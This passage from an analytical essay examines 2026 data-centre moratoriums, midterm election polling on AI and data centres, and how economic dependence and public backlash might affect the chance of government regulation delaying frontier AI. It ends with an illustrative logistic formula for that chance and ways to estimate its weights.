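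States have been slower to act than towns. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums in 2026. In the spring, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on data centres using more than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. On 14 July, New York became the first state with a moratorium when Governor Hochul signed an executive order halting projects above 50 megawatts, roughly the demand of 40,000 homes (Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026)). The order lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The stalled projects are worth $10 billion, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). No other state had followed by the midterms, though some local governments had started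 restricting data centres before anyone had proposed building one.

Legislatures have been more active on AI itself. In 2025, 38 states adopted around 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Few of them concerned frontier models. The main exceptions are the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require developers to disclose information and make plans rather than to wait.

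### What the midterms tested

In November 2025, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described data centres as a factor most people had overlooked in that month's state elections. A year later, campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats had outspent Republicans on these advertisements by more than three to one.

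How important AI and data centres seemed to voters depended on how pollsters asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but 90% said the same of government corruption and 89% of the cost of living. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the roughly 80,000 voters surveyed considered AI data centres crucial. When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, 3% chose AI data centres, ranking them 14th out of 15.

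TrueDot also tested the wording by randomly splitting its sample in two. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. The share reporting an influence was nearly twice as high when the question assumed there was one. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part people could see and vote against. That seems right, though OpenAI had an interest in a poll that made data centres look unimportant.

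The results by candidate are ambiguous too. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI "boosters". This means little unless we know how common boosters were among House Republicans. If 85% were boosters, about 13 of 15 chosen at random would be. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions evidence that points the other way: Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left their opponents with less to attack.

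Wisconsin is an example of that convergence. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship, at first opposed a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Across the country, of the 34 winners in governor's races that AP had called, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. An issue can change policy without changing who wins, because candidates adopt the popular position before election day.

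The election also tested Sacks's claim that growth is popular even if AI isn't. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the quarter before the vote, and the president's party lost both houses of Congress. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, but most were worried about petrol and groceries, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). Voters who struggle with prices evidently give a government little credit for growth that comes from building data centres. They might still punish it for a slump, which is all Lindblom's theory requires, but the hope of getting credit for the boom gives politicians little reason to protect it.

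### Dependence and backlash compared

| | Dependence on AI spending | Backlash against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Shareholders, chipmakers and builders, if a government slows AI | Neighbours of data centres, electricity customers and workers who fear replacement, if it doesn't |
| How visible the cost is | Share prices are visible; the link to an ordinary job mostly isn't | A building site and a monthly bill are hard to miss |
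| How quickly it acts | It builds up over years, but markets react to a threat within hours | A minor issue filled ballots within a year; it could fade as fast |
| Where it has most force | Governments that answer for the whole economy, and local treasuries that live on the tax | Zoning boards, town ballots and, since July 2026, governors' offices |

The comparison suggests that economic dependence should outweigh backlash in national politics, but not in local politics. A town that rejects a data centre avoids all of its noise and loses only a tiny part of the national boom, whereas a president who halted construction everywhere would be blamed for the whole loss. Maine fits this well. Its governor blocked a state moratorium in April, and voters in seven local contests approved pauses in November. Trump, who refused to slow AI, said that communities opposed to data centres "want to end up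 being backwards and poor" (Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

There are counterexamples at both the national and local levels. Nationally, the June block on Anthropic's models and the Senate's 99–1 vote to protect state AI laws both went against the industry. Locally, Loudoun County welcomed data centres for about 25 years before it changed its mind. Mills vetoed the pause after legislators refused to exempt one project in Jay, a town whose paper mill had closed in 2023. She put the town's hope of recovery ahead of a popular pause, so dependence can prevail locally even before the investment arrives.

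Examples from other countries suggest that the level of government matters less than whether the same people get the benefits and the burdens. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their demand for land and power, and in 2022 the Dutch government halted permits for the largest ones for nine months. Both were national decisions, but these are small, crowded countries where data centres are always fairly close to voters, and neither country depended on the industry for much of its growth. Both pauses also came before the AI boom, when the countries had less to lose by stopping.

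I think a better version of the hypothesis would be about which kinds of restriction governments accept. Governments at every level have restricted AI when the cost was small, as with the June block, or fell mostly on someone else. No government has yet accepted a large, lasting cost to its own economy to slow AI, and voters haven't yet forced one to.

### Slower AI, or data centres somewhere else

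The cancellations have not stopped the boom. Companies were building more data centres in the first half of 2026 than ever before, according to Vincent's *CBRE* (2026), which reports the property firm's figures, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest market for construction. Developers may have moved partly to avoid places like Loudoun, but cheaper land and available power would attract them to Georgia anyway. In August four large technology companies raised their investment plans (Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear*).

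Still, a company whose project is cancelled can't easily rent space instead, because only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant. In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might be late. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* attributes the delays to power shortages and permit problems as well as opposition. It is unclear how much each contributes, and they overlap because residents who worry about the grid often object to the power lines too.

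Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, that are due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's $260 billion is about 9% of that. If the industry's computing power triples every year and it permanently loses 9% of what it planned, it would reach any given total about a month late. Even if it lost half, the delay would be only seven or eight months, because a fast-growing industry soon makes up for a one-time loss.

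These figures probably exaggerate the effect on frontier AI so far. Developers often propose more sites than they intend to use, and some of the lost projects will reappear in other states. A company short of computing power can also keep training by serving fewer customers. And training is easier to move than most computing work, since it doesn't have to happen near the model's users. But fourteen of the November measures banned data centres above a certain size or power demand, mostly 25 megawatts, and a frontier training site can need many times that.

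Opposition would matter much more if it reduced the rate of growth year after year, for example because developers ran out of places with both power and willing neighbours. If computing power doubled each year instead of tripling, three years' growth would take almost five. Scattered local bans are unlikely to slow growth year after year while other counties and countries want the investment, but a national moratorium might. McLaren's article links to a report that some of the House Democrats due to take leading positions in the new Congress are urging one. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses.

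## Putting both feedbacks into a forecast

Local refusals of data centres have probably delayed frontier AI by a month or less, but a national moratorium could delay it by much more. Anyone forecasting when very capable AI will arrive therefore has to estimate how likely a moratorium is, and whether the boom makes one more or less likely. The best-known models of AI progress offer little help, because most leave regulation out or let the user set it in advance.

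### How existing models treat regulation

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. It divides the arrival of such AI into technical and sociopolitical steps, estimates the chance of each by 2043 if the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies these chances to get 0.4%. This method keeps the political odds the same however much of the economy comes to depend on AI.

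Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, discuss regulation at length, but only qualitatively. They give about even odds that AI will cause explosive growth, meaning world output growing by more than 30% a year, by 2100. Their discussion includes something like both feedbacks. Large, visible failures could scare people into restricting AI, and training's huge hardware needs would make restrictions easier to enforce for a while. But AI's economic value and military advantage would give governments strong reasons to allow it, and cheaper training would make any limit harder to enforce each year. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, and think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth.

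That judgement is about blocking growth for decades, so a two-year delay would count as a failure, even though it would matter a great deal to someone forecasting a date. The incentive they describe is also mostly the hope of future gains rather than dependence. In their main historical example, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers defeated the bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, which is closer to today's chip export controls than to a limit on a country's own developers.

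Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), includes the economic half of the entrenchment feedback. Investment pays for chips and research, AI takes over more of the economy's tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. Users can cap the largest training runs or tax hardware to see how the timeline changes, but they have to choose the policy themselves, because the model doesn't make a cap more likely after an accident or less likely during a boom. An imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time, and there is no government that faces elections. The model also omits rules that protect particular occupations, such as judges, which Epoch AI left for later versions.

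A forecaster could still use GATE to estimate part of a country's dependence. She could run it with and without a training cap and treat the lost output as the cost a government would face. The estimate would leave out any fall in share prices or panic among lenders, because the model has no market prices.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, deliberately leaves politics out of its forecasts. The group uses a model to predict when AI could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls the automated coder. It extrapolates from three measures: how much AI speeds up programmers, how much revenue the leading developer earns, and how long a coding task AI can complete. In a 2026 update, the forecasters acknowledged having been unclear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention. Their supplementary material implied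 that the dates did, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite. For their current dates, they assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

There are good reasons to forecast this way. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. But anyone who mistakes such a date for a plain prediction will expect AI too early. The AI Futures Project can now estimate how much a cut in computing power would slow progress, though not how likely a government is to order one. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but the group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

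In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a case in which the best policy does respond to progress. A new technology improves faster than the old one but may prove disastrous, and a disaster would do more harm the more powerful the technology is. Each sector of the economy can adopt the new technology now or wait. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted it can't go back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their numerical example, society initially puts the chance of a disaster at 20%, then lowers it to about 13% after ten years without one.

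They find that society should adopt such a technology slowly. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, society should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster improvement would make a disaster worse, and society would lose less by waiting because more of the benefit lies far in the future. These results assume that the damage would be between one and five times the output of the sectors using the technology.

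A tax on using the technology could produce this slow adoption. The tax would equal the expected harm that companies would not pay for themselves, so it would rise as the technology became more powerful and fall as people became less afraid of a disaster. In the example with 2.6% growth, greater power initially raises the tax by 2.6% a year and declining fear lowers it by 4%, so it falls by about 1.4% a year.

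The closest thing to dependence in this model is the chance that a sector can't go back after adopting the technology, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at one half. It has the opposite effect to the one in Sacks's argument, because a planner who knows that retreat will be difficult adopts the technology more slowly. A government that has already adopted it may find retreat too costly. The two claims are compatible, because Acemoglu and Lensman describe what a government should do before it becomes dependent, and the entrenchment feedback is about what it will probably do afterwards.

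Newer economic models have not filled this gap. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes companies that each profit from replacing workers but together destroy the demand they all need. It argues for early government action, partly because AI investment is largely irreversible, but it does not model whether governments would act. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) mentions a form of the backlash feedback, in which automation can increase inequality, which can cause political instability and so restrict further automation. But it mentions this only as a limitation and keeps the relevant numbers fixed.

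### A formula for the yearly chance

A simple model needs a starting chance and a term for each feedback. Call a government measure a major brake if it would hold up frontier AI for about a year. By this definition, the June block on Anthropic's models was not a major brake, and neither is a county's refusal of a data centre. The chance that the government of a leading AI country imposes one in a given year is

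*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *B* − *D*)))

Here *B* is the strength of the backlash and *D* is the strength of dependence, including the lobbying that a richer industry can afford. The constant *a* sets the chance *p* when *B* and *D* cancel out, and exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The formula keeps *p* between 0 and 1 whatever numbers go into it.

If *a* is −3 and *B* equals *D*, the odds of a major brake are about 1 to 20, a 4.7% chance. Each point added to *B* multiplies the odds by 2.7, and each point added to *D* divides them by 2.7. A 1.5-point lead for either side changes the odds by a factor of about 4.5. These numbers are illustrative. Setting *a* at −3 makes a major brake unlikely in an ordinary year, but not extremely unlikely.

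If the chance of a brake is 4.7% a year, the chance of avoiding one for five years is 0.953 to the fifth power, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of a brake. If a brake stops progress for twelve months, the expected delay is 22% of twelve months, or 2.6 months. The table shows the same calculation for three other cases, counting at most one brake in each.

| Case | Yearly chance | Chance over five years | Expected delay |
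|---|---|---|---|
| *B* and *D* rise equally | 4.7% | 22% | 2.6 months |
| *B* gains 1.5 on *D* | 18.2% | 63% | 7.6 months |
| *D* gains 1.5 on *B* | 1.1% | 5% | 0.6 months |
| Both reach 1.5, then a crash after two years sets *D* to zero | 4.7%, then 18.2% | 50% | 6.0 months |

If backlash and dependence grow equally, their effects cancel out, and the boom can become enormous without changing the chance of a brake. When the crash reduces dependence, the chance jumps to 18.2% even though nobody has become angrier. This may help explain why financial rules have so often followed crashes.

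A 1.5-point gain for backlash raises the expected delay by five months, but the same gain for dependence lowers it by only about two, because the chance of a delay was already low. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the expected delay is 4.1 months, even though the feedbacks are balanced on average. Uncertainty about which feedback will be stronger therefore increases the expected delay.

An average also hides how different the possible outcomes are. In the first case there is a 78% chance of no delay and a 22% chance of a full year's delay, so moving the forecast date back by the average of 2.6 months would describe an outcome that never happens in the model. It would be better to give both dates and the chance of each.

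The delay also depends on how far away the milestone is. The AI Futures Project calculates that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if AI kept advancing at three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*. That leaves about seven months for a government to act, and at 4.7% a year the expected delay is only about ten days. Regulation should matter more to forecasts of more distant milestones.

Even 2.6 months is small compared with the technical uncertainty. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland moved his median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Unless backlash far outpaces dependence, leaving regulation out of a forecast is probably a smaller error than the errors forecasters already worry about.

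### What the formula leaves out

Dependence may shorten or weaken a brake without preventing it. Suppose the chance of a brake over five years stays at 22%, but the brake only halves the speed of AI progress and the government lifts it after six months. The expected delay falls from 2.6 months to just under three weeks. Equal growth in *B* and *D* could therefore reduce the delay even if it left the chance of a brake unchanged. A fuller model would need separate estimates of how long a brake lasts and how much it slows progress.

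A government's attempt to slow AI can also fail for technical reasons. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. If a government acts after a dangerous model has spread, its ban could stay in force for years with little effect.

AI spending also increases both backlash and dependence. Suppose that each is proportional to spending, and that *B* is now 1 and *D* is 0.8. If spending triples, they become 3 and 2.4, and the yearly chance of a brake rises from 5.7% to 8.3%. If dependence had started 0.2 ahead instead, the chance would have fallen from 3.9% to 2.7%. Growth in spending therefore widens whatever gap already exists. A forecaster who varied *B* and *D* independently would get too many scenarios in which one rises sharply while the other hardly changes.

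For the same reason, a crash might reduce backlash as well as dependence. If it set *D* to zero but convinced many people that AI had been overhyped, so that *B* fell from 1.5 to 0.5, the chance would rise only to 7.6%. A brake would also reduce dependence by cutting AI spending, which would make the next brake easier to impose unless the first one calmed the public.

A disaster could matter more than either feedback. If a disaster added 4 points for a year, the chance of a brake that year would be 73% with the feedbacks balanced, and still 38% with dependence 1.5 points ahead. In the balanced case, a 5% chance of such a disaster each year would raise the average yearly chance of a brake from 4.7% to 8.2%, and disaster years would account for nearly half of that 8.2%. A forecaster might therefore improve her forecast more by studying accidents than by studying lobbying. OpenAI's incident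 in July 2026 evidently had a much smaller effect than a 4-point disaster, since the White House responded to the resulting alarm with voluntary promises.

Rivalry between states needs its own term, *R*, which would lower the odds as *D* does. Without it, a researcher might mistake the effect of fear of China for an effect of dependence. If the −3 already includes a rivalry effect of 1 point, a trustworthy inspection agreement with China that removed that effect would raise the yearly chance from 4.7% to 11.9%, even if AI spending stayed the same.

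### Estimating the weights

To replace the invented numbers, a researcher would have to connect *B* and *D* to things she can measure. She might assume that *D* equals the percentage of GDP that would be lost if AI spending stopped, multiplied by a weight for how much that loss deters a government. If the loss is 2% and the weight is 0.75, *D* is 1.5. Economists can estimate the loss, but the weight has to come from political evidence. *B* needs a similar weight, perhaps on the share of voters who want AI to slow down.

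A researcher could compare how members of Congress from the same party vote on AI bills when their districts have different amounts of AI investment. This would mostly measure the difference between the two effects, because a data centre brings both tax revenue and noise to the same district. If members vote the same way, that could mean that neither effect matters or that both are strong and cancel out.

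Some districts experience more of one feedback than the other. People across the county line from a data centre may have to pay for new power lines without getting any of the tax revenue, so their representatives' votes would mainly show the effect of backlash. Votes by representatives of a suburb with many technology shareholders and no data centres would mainly show the effect of dependence. Developers prefer places where officials already welcome them, which could make investment seem to increase political support more than it does. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying places that attracted data centres for reasons unrelated to current politics, such as an old fibre-optic cable.

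Even a perfect comparison of districts would miss much of the dependence that matters nationally. If every member of Congress fears a stock market crash, that fear reduces support for slowing AI everywhere, and comparing districts can't reveal the effect. There are more local votes on data centres to study, but local and national governments seem to weigh the costs differently, so the results may not apply to Congress.

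There have also been few useful votes. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 to protect state AI laws in 2025, senators from states with many data centres voted the same way as senators from states with hardly any. A House vote on a national moratorium would probably be much more informative.

Parliamentary debates would offer more data. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, distinguishes compensating workers for disruption from deciding whether to accelerate or constrain AI. A researcher could count how often each country's politicians call for constraint and see whether the number falls as AI investment grows. But these calls may not predict policy, since a party may demand constraint in opposition and drop the demand in government.

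Financial markets could help to separate cause from effect. Meng and Rode measured how the Waxman–Markey bill's chances affected share prices. A researcher could test the reverse effect for AI by checking whether a law to slow it becomes more likely after AI shares fall for an unrelated reason. The fall in Nvidia's shares in November 2026 comes close to such a case because it was partly due to troubles at the company itself. But investors were also worried about limits on data centres at the time, so the shares may have fallen partly because regulation already seemed more likely.

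Major national brakes are too rare to provide much evidence. By a common rule of thumb, estimating each weight takes about ten events, so estimating *B* and *D* together would take about twenty. At 4.7% a year, one country would take about 420 years to produce that many. The United States has imposed no major brake in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but this hardly distinguishes between the cases in the table. The chance of four years without one is 82% if the yearly chance is 4.7%, 96% if it is 1.1%, and still 45% if it is 18.2%. Including brakes on coal, tobacco and banking would add events, but governments may not weigh the costs in the same way for AI.

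For now, forecasters must rely on judgement, but they can make it explicit. A forecaster could first estimate the chance of a major brake next year, then estimate it again assuming that AI spending has collapsed but public anger hasn't changed. If her answers are 5% and 18%, she thinks the odds would rise about fourfold, which implicitly sets *D* at about 1.4. If both answers are 5%, she doesn't think dependence matters.
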